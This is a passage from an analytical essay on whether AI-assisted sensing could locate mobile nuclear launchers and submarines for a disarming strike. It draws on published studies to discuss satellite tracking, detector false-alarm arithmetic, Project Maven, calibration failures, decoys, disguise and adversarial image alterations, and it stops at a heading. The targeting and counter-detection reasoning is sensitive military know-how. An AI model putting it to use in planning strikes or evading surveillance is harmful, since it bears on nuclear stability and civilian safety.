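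Turns are another problem because on almost every bend the launcher briefly moves at right angles to the line of sight and vanishes from the moving-target display. Li calculates that one such disappearance lasts 36 to 100 seconds, in which time the launcher covers 200 to 560 meters. The radar can pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction several vehicles reappear and the radar cannot determine which one it had been following.

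The crew can make tracking harder still by surrounding the vehicle with flat panels that reflect the radar beam away from the satellite. If the panels cut the strength of the echo to a fifth, Li's system would need 50 satellites instead of 21. At a fiftieth it would need 200, and at a thousandth, Li's theoretical limit, 2,139. In 2007, a system of that size looked absurd. By April 2024, SpaceX had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit, according to Fetter and Sankaran. The number of satellites is no longer an obvious barrier, but Li's calculation assumes that each one carries a powerful radar, which small commercial satellites do not.

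Li acknowledges that more satellites would also help with some of the blocked views, because one might have a clear line of sight when another did not. The weakest part of the model today is therefore its estimate of how often a single satellite would detect the launcher. Identifying the launcher after a gap is a more lasting problem, because the radar may detect every vehicle leaving the junction without showing which one is the launcher.

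Small chances of losing a track also add up. Suppose a tracking system keeps a launcher in view through 99 percent of handovers from one satellite to the next. Handovers every 13 minutes come to about 110 a day, and the chance of keeping the track through all of them is 0.99^110, or about one in three. If the system is following 100 launchers, the chance of keeping them all through a single handover is only 37 percent. The attacker can search for lost launchers, but others may drop out of view in the meantime.

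Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, built more detailed models in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and simulated many random cases to see how often each would detect a launcher. The thesis also models how the attacker's uncertainty about a launcher's position grows and how warheads would cover the resulting area, in attacks on a peer and on a weaker opponent. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat it.

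The price estimate is the most likely to become outdated, since it implies several billion dollars per satellite if 50 are enough. The finding about countermeasures does not depend on it. In a later talk at Stanford, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together. MacDonald argued that earlier studies had assumed careless launcher crews, and that simple changes in how crews operate could make mobile missiles survivable now. The result therefore depends on good practice, and a state that rarely rehearses dispersal, or moves its launchers along the same few roads, may not get the protection the model predicts.

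Lieber and Press are more optimistic about tracking. Horowitz and colleagues report that the two assume a satellite passes over the roads every 24 minutes, while drones and other aircraft watch from longer range. In 24 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 16 kilometers, so just before the next pass it could be somewhere within a circle of about 800 square kilometers. The aircraft therefore have to do much of the tracking. They cannot fly over the opponent's territory in peacetime, and in a war they would have to survive its air defenses. From outside the border, they could not observe the interior of a country the size of Russia or China.

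In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) similarly argues for combining sensors. Bracken contrasts the occasional satellite passes of the Cold War with today's repeated, unobtrusive contact through satellites, drone video, hacked computers, phone tracking and human informants. In this account, AI would direct the sensors and combine their results, and no single technology would be enough. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* makes the narrower claim that combining radar and optical images threatens the survivability of mobile missiles because concealment now has to defeat both.

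The argument is strongest where the sensors fail for different reasons. Cloud blocks cameras but not radar, and a hacked phone may reveal a launcher hidden under trees. But a tunnel hides a vehicle from both cameras and radar, and a crew that leaves its phones behind and keeps radio silence removes two more sources. The informants and hacked computers that Bracken mentions could be the most valuable part of the system because they might reveal where a launcher is going before it moves, but their reliability is almost impossible to judge from outside.

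### The quiet submarine

Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. A satellite cannot photograph a submarine at patrol depth or detect it directly by radar, so searchers have to rely on its effects on the surface, its magnetism or its sound.

A submarine moving fast at shallow depth raises waves 10 to 20 centimeters high. Fetter and Sankaran think a radar satellite might detect them in its most detailed mode, but only if the operators already knew where to point it. When the radar scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. The waves shrink rapidly as the submarine goes deeper or slows down. At a depth of 100 meters and a speed of 5 knots (about 9 kilometers an hour), it produces no detectable surface waves, so better analysis of the radar images cannot reveal it.

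Steel hulls distort the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have used magnetometers to look for this distortion since the Second World War. Their range is limited because a submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so it is 1,000 times weaker at ten times the range. Conventional magnetometers can detect a missile submarine with low magnetism at a few hundred meters. Superconducting sensors that are 1,000 times more sensitive could extend this to a few kilometers, and a sensor at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometers.

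Software can recover a signal weaker than the noise around it by averaging many measurements, but this takes time. Averaging partly cancels random noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio improves with the square root of the number of measurements. If a magnetometer needs one second to detect a submarine at 500 meters, it would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, at 5 kilometers, where the field is 1,000 times weaker. A submarine moving at 5 knots would cross the 10-kilometer-wide circle around the sensor in about an hour.

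A cluster of some 250 sensors could collect enough data in that hour if the noise were purely random, but it isn't, because the Earth's magnetic field changes constantly in response to the solar wind and to processes inside the planet. Fetter and Sankaran put these fluctuations at many orders of magnitude above the sensitivity of superconducting sensors. Machine learning might well help by learning the pattern of the background from many sensors and subtracting it. The subtraction would still have to be accurate enough to reveal a signal far smaller than the noise, and the equipment would have to work unattended at sea.

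Sound travels far in water, so navies listen for submarines with arrays of underwater microphones and combine the recordings so that sound from one direction stands out. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so a submarine that emits a hundredth as much sound power is audible at only a tenth of the distance. US listening systems followed many of the noisier Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and designers have since spent decades making submarines quieter. In practice, the ocean bends and channels sound, which can lengthen or shorten these ranges, and the noise levels of modern submarines are secret.

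Under the same simple rule, software that needed only a tenth of the present signal-to-noise ratio would extend the listening range about threefold and cut the number of sensors needed to cover a given area to a tenth. This would matter a great deal in a strait, but a searcher in the open ocean would still have an enormous area to cover.

Fetter and Sankaran illustrate this with a hypothetical magnetic sensor that works reliably at 5 kilometers. To cover the whole area in which US missile submarines can patrol, an opponent would need millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, operating continuously. These numbers are comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in flight, or ships at sea, at any one time.

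*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 blog post by pimpale, argues that AI could overcome barriers of this kind, mainly by speeding up military research and cutting the cost of each satellite, sensor or weapon by orders of magnitude. Systems that are known but unaffordable would then become practical. Pimpale expects AI to have the necessary abilities in the mid-2030s. They may come sooner, given how fast AI progressed in 2026, but the argument does not depend on the date.

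This is a better argument than a claim that software will find the submarine in existing data, because it assumes short detection ranges and makes up for them with large numbers of drones. A fleet of 100,000 underwater drones would cost $100 billion at $1 million each, or $10 billion at $100,000 each. A superpower could afford $10 billion and perhaps $100 billion. The post also acknowledges that even very capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to carry out experiments. For submarine detection, those include long trials at sea, which an attacker can arrange with its own submarines but not with its opponent's.

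Cheap drones would also be unable to track a submarine after finding it. A submarine moving at 5 knots can travel about 220 kilometers between daily scans, so something has to follow it as soon as a drone detects it. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered underwater drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The submarine's crew could respond by releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

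An attacker might avoid searching the whole ocean by waiting for submarines at a port or a narrow passage. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a line of magnetic sensors with a range of a few kilometers could detect very quiet submarines in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. According to the post, only a handful of an opponent's submarines may be at sea in peacetime. AI could plausibly help most at these known locations, by picking out a submarine's faint signal and steering a drone after it. But a submarine already on patrol when the sensors are installed does not have to pass them until it returns to port, which may be months later.

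## How software finds launchers and how often it is wrong

After a satellite photographs a launcher, somebody still has to find it in the picture, and searching by eye is slow. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), three student analysts took an average of about 57 hours to search 88,640 square kilometers of coastal southeastern China for air-defense missile sites. Russia is almost 200 times that size, so at the same rate one analyst would need about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to search the whole country once.

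Software can search the same images in hours. Whether an attacker could use the results to aim weapons depends on how often the software is wrong and how rare launchers are among the vehicles it examines.

### From labeled images to a list of candidates

Designers build a modern detector by collecting examples of its target rather than programming in a description. A training procedure then finds the visual patterns that separate targets from everything else. Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri built a detector of this kind to search the Chinese coast.

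They began with 94 labeled images of known missile sites elsewhere in China. For each site, they added four images of the ground 5 kilometers to the north, south, east and west as examples of similar terrain without missiles. Because 94 examples are few, they made thousands of altered copies of each image by rotating, mirroring and shifting it. Military programs can obtain more original images. Training a single algorithm for *Project Maven* might take 10,000 labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the program.

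The detector is a neural network, which uses multiplication and addition to turn the pixels of an image into a score between 0 and 1. The Missouri network had about 48 million adjustable numbers. During training, a computer compares each image's score with its label, 1 for a missile site and 0 for empty ground, and changes the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. The team started with a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs, so it needed only fine-tuning. They tested it on labeled images kept out of the training.

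To search the satellite images, the software cut them into 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 meters wide, and flagged every square that scored above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real sites. In tests, the detector flagged 96.7 percent of the real sites at a threshold of 0.5 and 94.5 percent at 0.99. The team chose 0.99 because they expected the lower threshold to produce an impractical number of false alarms. The software then merged neighboring flags into single candidate locations and ranked them for people to review.

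In the Chinese search, 9,278 squares scored above 0.99. They merged into 2,079 candidate locations, of which 15 were real missile sites. A score of 0.99 therefore does not mean that a square has a 99 percent chance of containing a target. One reason is that a fifth of the training images showed a site, compared with about one square in 77,000 in the search.

### Detection probability, false alarm rate and precision

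Three ratios describe a detector's errors:

- Detection probability is the share of real targets in view that the system flags.
- False alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the system flags as targets.
- Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

Precision depends on the other two ratios, but also on how many harmless objects there are for each target. If the harmless objects are trucks, then:

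precision = (launchers × detection probability) / (launchers × detection probability + trucks × false alarm rate)

A detector can therefore have a high detection probability and a low false alarm rate and still produce a list of mostly mistakes. In the Chinese search, the software flagged fewer than one square in 2,000, but only 0.7 percent of the candidates on its list were correct.

Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the software labels correctly, can be even more misleading. If software examined 100 launchers and a million trucks and flagged nothing, it would still label about 99.99 percent of them correctly. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, warns that training can push a detector toward this behavior because images of launchers are much scarcer than images of other vehicles. Designers can correct the imbalance by adding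 artificial images of launchers, but Loss notes that the software may then flag ordinary vehicles that resemble the launchers in those images.

### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

Suppose an attacker's sensors have photographed all 100 of an opponent's mobile launchers and a million trucks of similar size. The table shows what different detectors would flag.

| Detection probability | False alarm rate | Launchers flagged | Trucks flagged | Precision |
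|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

There are 10,000 trucks for every launcher, so even a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, or one truck in 10,000, produces slightly more false flags than true ones. At 0.1 percent, more than nine flags in ten are wrong. Aiming two warheads at every flagged vehicle would take 380 warheads at the lower rate and 2,180 at the higher one, even if none of the vehicles moved.

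The last row shows what might happen if the attacker lowered the threshold to miss fewer launchers. The software would find nine more, but it would also produce thousands of extra false alarms. An attacker who wants to disarm an opponent has a strong reason to accept those false alarms, since every launcher missing from the list survives unless a weapon happens to hit it.

Fetter and Sankaran are more pessimistic, writing that a false alarm rate of only 0.01 percent could generate about 100 false targets for every true one, a precision of about 1 percent. That would require about a million similar vehicles per launcher (1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100). For Russia's 198 mobile launchers, the total would be about 198 million vehicles, which is more than the country's population. The ratio is therefore too high for Russia if the software examines each vehicle once and only large trucks resemble a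 launcher. It is more plausible for a state with very few launchers and heavy traffic, or for a search that examines the same roads many times a day and produces new false alarms on each pass.

An attacker can measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic because trucks are everywhere. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need to run the software on about 300,000 different trucks without a single false alarm, which is manageable. The detection probability, which matters most for a disarming strike, is harder to measure because testers need images of the opponent's launchers as they would look when dispersed and hidden, and an attacker may have very few of these.

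### Checking a flag with a second sensor

The attacker could check each flagged vehicle with a different sensor, for example by following a photograph with a radar image. Suppose the camera's detector flags 90 launchers and 100 trucks, and the radar's detector then correctly confirms 90 percent of launchers and mistakenly confirms 1 percent of trucks.

| Check | Launchers left on the list | Trucks left on the list | Precision |
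|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Radar check, independent errors | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Radar check, half of the flagged trucks fool both sensors | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| Radar check, all of the flagged trucks fool both sensors | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The second sensor removes almost all of the false flags if the two sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a truck mistaken for a launcher on camera is no more likely than any other truck to be mistaken for one on radar. If the same feature causes both errors, the second sensor removes few trucks but still loses nine launchers, and precision can fall.

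A camera and a radar are unlikely to be completely independent, because both respond to a vehicle's size and shape. The official US survey of the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, which Loss quotes, found that aircrews could not distinguish some Iraqi tanker trucks from missile launchers by either infrared or radar. A second sensor helps more if it detects something unrelated to appearance, such as the launcher crew's radio transmissions.

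Another look with the same sensor can also help if a shadow or a patch of glare made a truck look like a launcher, because the shadow or glare will probably be gone an hour later. But a truck with the length, axles and cylindrical load of a launcher will look the same on every pass.

An attacker who requires two sensors to agree will miss launchers that only one of them detects, but can avoid this by keeping every vehicle that either sensor flags. Suppose both sensors examined all the traffic, each with a 90 percent detection probability and a 0.01 percent false alarm rate, and their errors were independent. Together they would flag 99 launchers and about 200 trucks, and precision would fall to 33 percent.

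### Missile sites in southeastern China

In the Missouri experiment, the software's list of candidates made the search much faster, even though almost all of them were wrong. The 2,079 candidates covered 0.15 percent of the area the software had searched. Four people with no experience of image analysis reviewed them all in an average of 42 minutes, or a little over one second per candidate. They found 86 percent of the area's 16 missile sites, and 95 percent of the locations they accepted were real. More experienced analysts who had searched by eye found 85 percent, also with 95 percent precision, but took 81 times as long.

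The reviewers could not have found all 16 sites, because one was missing from the list. The neural network had given it a score of 0.99999, but no neighboring square had a high score, so the software that merged the flags discarded it as a stray. A detector's test results do not cover such mistakes in later steps.

Three years later, researchers at the same university searched the area again with a newer network, described in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020). The network averaged 99.4 percent accuracy on its test images. In the search, it found all 16 sites but also flagged 338 places that were not missile sites, for a precision of 4.5 percent.

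They then trained separate detectors for the parts of a missile site: launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. The software searched for these parts at each of the 354 candidate locations and used the results to decide which locations to keep. All the evidence came from optical images.

| Method | Real sites on the list (of 16) | False sites on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
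| 2017 detector | 15 | 2,064 | 0.7% |
| 2020 detector | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| 2020 detector with parts, keeping every real site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 2020 detector with parts, best balance of errors | 15 | 11 | 58% |

In three years, the number of false sites fell by a factor of about 50, while the software still found every real one. The improvement is real but probably somewhat overstated, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of methods on the same 16 sites and reported the best. Sixteen sites is also a small sample, so finding all of them is compatible with a true detection probability of only about 80 percent.

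The detector for launch vehicles is the closest of these to what a counterforce strike would need, although the vehicles carry air-defense missiles, not ballistic missiles. In tests it flagged 99.7 percent of the images that showed a launch vehicle and 0.6 percent of those that did not. Most of the images without a launch vehicle showed nearby ground instead of trucks, so the test provides little evidence of how often the detector would flag a truck by mistake. If the 0.6 percent rate did apply to trucks, a million trucks would produce about 6,000 false alarms. When the team made the test harder by adding images of empty launch pads and missiles, the detection rate for launch vehicles fell to 97.5 percent.

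Radar tests can have a similar limitation. Marcum and colleagues cite a method that reached 96 percent accuracy on MSTAR, a collection of airborne radar images of 15 types of small target, such as tanks and armored personnel carriers. That result measures how well software can distinguish between the vehicles in the collection. On a real road, most vehicles belong to none of the 15 types, and the software has to reject them.

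These measurements are old for a fast-moving field, and current models would very likely do better on the same images. In the example with a million trucks, an attacker would need to cut the false alarm rate to 0.001 percent to reach 90 percent precision. No physical limit prevents this when a launcher is in plain view in a sharp image, so false alarms from ordinary traffic may well become a minor problem.

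### Project Maven's accuracy and speed

Project Maven's first field trial used video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. UAS Vision, a drone news site, reported that after a few days the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several software updates, the figure was about 80 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives 80 percent, citing Defense One.

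In a later comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct about 84 percent of the time. The images and objects may have differed from those in the earlier test, so the lower figure does not show that Maven had become worse. Neither test gives Maven's precision, because a single percentage of correct identifications does not separate missed objects from false alarms. The comparison was made before the military added large language models to the system.

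Maven's gains in speed are much clearer. Its current platform, the Maven Smart System, highlights images for analysts to review and sends approved targets to the units that fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using the system matched the performance of a US targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterward.

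Processing more targets does not make any one of them more likely to be real. If one in ten were wrong at both 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day, mistakes would rise from 100 a day to 500. Wide use is not evidence of accuracy either. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This counts against claims that Maven has been proven to improve targeting. But a rise in civilian deaths is a poor measure of the software's error rate, because deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order, where they strike and which weapons they use.

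### Sorting targets in advance and finding them now

The US and Israeli strikes launched against Iran on February 28, 2026 show how fast a modern targeting system can work. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from RUSI, a British defense research institute, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The paper attributes this scale to decades of data collated from many sources, and it describes Israeli databases that store and update thousands of targets before a war begins. A counterforce planner could store the positions of silos, garrisons, warhead stores and command posts in the same way, but not those of dispersed launchers, which have no lasting position.

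The Chinese missile sites were fixed too, so it did not matter if the images were months old. Marcum and colleagues note that launch vehicles are not always present or visible at a site, because crews move them between sites or put them in nearby buildings. A correctly identified site had therefore been built for missiles, but may not have had any there that day.

The sites were also much larger than a single vehicle. At a resolution of 1 meter, a site 200 meters across fills about 31,000 pixels, while a DF-31 launcher fills 45. The site's ring of launch pads also makes a distinctive pattern.

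Time matters far more when the target moves. The Missouri software took about 13 hours on four processors to search the area in 2017. An attacker today could use many more and faster processors, which could cut the computing time to minutes. But people would still have to review the results. In the 42 minutes the novices took, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could travel 28 kilometers.

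A strike list also has to account for every individual launcher. If software correctly flags a launcher on one road and then a launcher on another road half an hour later, the attacker may have found two launchers or the same one twice. Even if the software identifies the vehicle type perfectly every time, a list of 100 correct flags could include duplicates and omit some of the opponent's 100 launchers.

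General vision-language models, which work with pictures and text together, may help with some of these problems. A user can ask one to look for a long vehicle with escorts near a tunnel entrance, without training a new detector, and the model can use the surroundings as well as the vehicle's shape. Loss's 2019 judgment that software had only a limited ability to infer a vehicle's function from its visible features now looks too pessimistic. But Loss also argued that vehicles are really distinguished by their role, which pictures are a poor guide to, and better models do not remove this difficulty. A real launcher and a good replica may differ only in what is inside the missile canister, which neither a photograph nor a radar image of the outside would show.

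## Accuracy in new conditions and against deception

Developers usually test a detector on images held back from the collection used to train it. These test images come from the same satellites, seasons and places as the training images, so a high score shows only that the detector works on similar images. An attacker also needs to know how well it works on different kinds of images and how much to trust a reported match.

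Robustness is the degree to which a detector keeps its performance when conditions differ from those in its training data. Calibration is the match between a detector's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector flags 100 vehicles as launchers, each with 90 percent confidence, about 90 of them are launchers.

Calibration and accuracy don't always go together. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher. Software that gave every vehicle a 0.01 percent chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish launchers from other vehicles. A detector that was correct for 95 percent of the vehicles it flagged would be far more useful. But if it reported 99.9 percent confidence each time, a planner who took that figure literally would expect one mistake in every 1,000 flagged vehicles, when there would actually be 50.

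Calibration can also fail when vehicles look exactly as they did in training but launchers are much rarer on the road than in the training images. An attacker who knows roughly how rare launchers are can correct for this with simple arithmetic. No similar correction exists for launchers that look different from those in training, because nobody knows in advance what scores the detector will give them.

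### When the picture changes

A neural network trained to distinguish missile launchers from trucks learns any pattern that separates the two sets of training images, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with launchers. If most of the launcher pictures were taken on concrete inside a garrison and most of the truck pictures on asphalt, the network may depend on the concrete. It would still do well on test pictures from the same garrisons, but fail on pictures of launchers on a forest road.

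The vehicle's own appearance changes too. From the side, a launcher shows its wheels, cab and long missile canister, but from directly above it is a narrow rectangle. A vehicle 4 meters high casts a 2.3-meter shadow when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and a 15-meter shadow when the sun is at 15 degrees, as it may be in winter. Snow can cover the vehicle's outline, and summer leaves can hide part of it. In a radar image, the pattern of bright spots on a metal vehicle can change when the vehicle turns a few degrees. The opponent may also introduce a new launcher with a different cab or an extra axle after the attacker has finished training the detector.

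Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2017 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that shows how narrow this learning can be. Networks trained on pictures with one type of visual noise consistently beat people at recognizing pictures with that noise, but did extremely poorly on pictures with another type. Later networks, trained on much larger and more varied collections, are far more robust to ordinary changes like this, but they too do best in conditions that their training data cover.

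### Right a quarter of the time and 90 percent confident

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, disclosed that an experimental target-recognition program had failed badly in a test when conditions changed (Patrick Tucker, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One). He said the program first analyzed data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 percent.

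A planner who relied on the program's confidence estimate would therefore have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications, but would have got about 75. Simpson considered this false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data instead of the algorithm.

Simpson did not publicly name the program or the sensors, or say how many images the testers used. Even a small sample could reveal a gap this wide. If the program had been right in 5 of 20 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 9 and 49 percent, but not near 90.

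The meaning of the 25 percent is less clear. It could mean that three-quarters of the program's flags were wrong, in which case an attacker relying on it would waste most of the weapons, or that the program found only a quarter of the missiles, in which case the rest would survive. Simpson also did not explain whether the 90 percent was an average of the program's scores or was calculated another way. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change reduced the program's accuracy.

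Military Times later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original account does not say that the test took place in the field. It describes a program trained on too narrow a range of images. Developers could probably have avoided this failure by adding overhead images to the training data, so the case is weak evidence about what a well-prepared detector can do in 2026.

A network's confidence score gives no independent warning of an error, because the same network that misclassifies an unfamiliar image also calculates the score. Many classifiers also divide a total of 100 percent among the categories they were trained on. If the only categories are "launcher" and "truck", an object that resembles neither still has to go into one of them, possibly with a high score. Developers can add a category for unfamiliar objects or train a separate program to detect them, but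 they then have to test whether this works on the kinds of unfamiliar object that the opponent will present.

### Can better software make up for scarce data?

Pictures of an opponent's launchers are harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians or traffic lights. Loss and Johnson argue in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (2019) that better algorithms cannot make up for the shortage. The few labeled pictures of real launchers may not cover every model, and artificial pictures bring the extra false alarms that Loss describes.

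The rest of their argument comes from machine-learning theory. A flexible algorithm learns chance features of its training images along with the real patterns, and can fail catastrophically on new data. An algorithm that learns only the strongest patterns avoids that failure but may do poorly on any one image. No algorithm is best at every problem, and some error always remains. They add that software comes close to perfection only in predictable settings, whereas a counterforce strike is contested and happens once, so nobody can check the software against real experience beforehand. They conclude that image recognition could never guarantee finding every target.

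Three weeks later, Kallenborn (2019) replied in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*. He accepted the technical limits but argued that they matter less because AI works alongside other sources of intelligence. Spies may learn how the opponent hides its forces. Drones can collect more training data at known bases, and cheap swarms with different sensors can reduce false alarms. People can check what the software flags and narrow the search by watching where a vehicle or submarine sets out. An attacker also doesn't need to find everything every day. It can wait for a brief period when it has located all of the opponent's forces, perhaps with some luck.

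Parts of Loss and Johnson's theoretical case do not hold up well. Very large networks often do better on new images than smaller ones, even though they are flexible enough to memorize their training data. It is true that no algorithm is best at every problem, but an attacker needs only one that works on launchers. Loss and Johnson also use the problem of finding the shortest route through many cities to show that difficulty can grow faster than computing power. Checking every route through 60 cities is impossible, but by 2006 mathematicians had used better methods to find a route through 85,900 points and prove it was the shortest.

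Scarce training data is also less of an obstacle than it was. The University of Missouri team needed only 94 labeled missile sites because it started from a pretrained network. Today's pretrained models have learned from far more images, and a user can describe a target to them in words or show them a few examples. But the Missouri sites were large, distinctive in layout and undisguised. The result shows that a detector can learn a visible pattern from few examples, which is easier than learning to find disguised targets.

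Synthetic images have improved in a similar way. When Loss and Johnson wrote about them in 2019, they meant distorted copies of real photographs. Developers can now build a three-dimensional model of a launcher from parade photographs and generate pictures of it from any angle, in any season and on any road. Such pictures would probably have helped with the Air Force program's overhead view. Radar images are harder to simulate because they depend on materials and small details that a parade photograph may not show.

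Synthetic images can contain only what their makers know or can imagine. If the opponent covers its launchers with a type of net that the attacker has never seen, the attacker's synthetic images will leave out the net or show the wrong one. Testing the detector on synthetic images would not reveal the mistake, because the test images would contain the same mistake as the training images. A larger pretrained model may detect launchers under the net better than a small detector would, but the attacker would have no images of the real net to measure how much better.

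Two of Loss and Johnson's points therefore still hold despite the progress since 2019. An attacker cannot fully test its software before an actual strike, and no algorithm can distinguish a launcher from a truck if both produce the same image.

Kallenborn sensibly answers the second point by proposing the use of other evidence. For example, knowing that a vehicle came out of a missile garrison can settle what it is when an image is ambiguous. Human checking is less helpful than it sounds, because analysts who review flagged vehicles can remove false alarms but do not look at the million vehicles that the software passed over. A launcher among those would ruin a disarming strike.

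An attacker who waits for a lucky moment must also be able to recognize it. Suppose all of an opponent's launchers are in view on one day in 100. If a detection system correctly reports this on 90 percent of those days, and wrongly reports it on 5 percent of the others, only about 15 percent of its reports would be right, and an attacker who acted on them would usually strike while some launchers were out of view.

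### Decoys and disguise

Decoys are false targets made to look real, such as dummy launchers. They use up the attacker's weapons and lower the precision of its target list. Disguise makes a real target look ordinary, as when a launcher is built to resemble a freight truck. This lowers the detection probability and keeps launchers off the list.

The table shows how many objects an attacker would have to hit to be sure of destroying 100 launchers if it could not tell real launchers from decoys.

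| What the opponent does | Objects to hit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Adds 300 convincing decoys | 400 |
| Disguises its launchers among a million trucks | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the same disguise, but a clue rules out 99 percent of the trucks | 10,100 |

An attacker with many warheads might be willing to hit 400 objects, but it could not hit 10,000, let alone a million. Disguising launchers as ordinary traffic therefore protects them better than decoys do where traffic is heavy, but one leaked secret could expose every launcher that relies on the disguise. If the attacker recognizes a decoy, the defender loses only the protection of that decoy, unless all the decoys share the same flaw.

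The opponent can also make real launchers look like imperfect decoys. An attacker that trains software to ignore decoys would then also be training it to ignore some real launchers. To avoid this, the attacker would have to keep suspected decoys on its target list and use weapons on them.

Submarines can have decoys as well. Kallenborn recommends unmanned undersea vehicles that imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and writes that Russia is reportedly developing some.

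The Soviet Union spent several years on the disguised missile truck that Fetter and Sankaran describe. Military Review's *Project of a mobile ground-based missile system "Courier"* traces it to a July 1983 government decree that ordered a missile to match the American Midgetman, a small mobile missile then in development. The Courier was about 11 meters long and weighed about 17 tons, so it could fit in an ordinary semi-trailer or a standard cargo container. In September 1984, engineers began trials of a civilian truck and trailer at a test site near Moscow. They then drove it for a long time on public highways, including the road from Leningrad to Odessa, and measured the loads on the cargo.

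According to Military Review, almost all the project's documents are still classified. Some sources report that the disguised version never got beyond preliminary research, partly because no suitable communication and control equipment would fit on a civilian truck. According to FAS's *RSS-40 Kuryer*, the Soviet government cancelled the whole missile program in October 1991, before any flight tests. The Courier is therefore good evidence that a nuclear-armed state took disguise seriously, but not that the disguise would have worked. A missile crew needs equipment that a freight company does not, because it has to receive orders, guard a warhead and raise a missile.

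TWZ's *The Soviet Union's Railway-Based Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Had An Inflatable Nosecone* describes the Molodets, a system of disguised missile trains that became operational in December 1987. About 10 trains were running by 1988, with cars that looked like refrigerated vans or passenger cars. Each train had launch cars, seven command cars, a fuel car and two diesel locomotives, and the system needed specially refurbished track around its bases. An observer who knew that combination could have identified a train even though each car looked ordinary.

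Soviet and Russian forces treat such deception as a professional skill. A CIA study of the Cuban missile crisis explains that the Russian term *maskirovka* covers everything from camouflaging troops to misleading an opponent about a whole operation, and that officers specialize in it. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist questions the belief that AI and surveillance will see through all of this deception.

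### Pictures altered to mislead software

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that software misclassifies it. The alteration may be too slight for a person to notice. Unlike a camouflage net, which hides a vehicle from both people and software, an adversarial example exploits differences between how people and neural networks process images. Researchers have made adversarial examples out of physical objects as well as digital images, for example by altering stop signs to fool automated cars.

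Fetter and Sankaran stress that an alteration made to mislead one network often misleads others, including software that works differently. An opponent might therefore be able to fool the attacker's program without stealing it. Defenses against such alterations have often failed. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defenses, although they found no single attack that worked against all of them. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can count on winning.

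Altering a launcher to fool a detector is harder than altering a stop sign. The alteration would have to work from several angles, in changing light and at the resolution of a satellite whose details the opponent may not know. An alteration that misleads a camera may not affect a radar. The opponent also cannot test it on the attacker's real system. These are good reasons to doubt that a state would rely on adversarial examples alone for its survival, but it could add them to nets, decoys and tunnels at little extra cost. Both sides would then depend on how the detector responded to the alterations, which neither had tested.

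### The Patriot's eleven software changes

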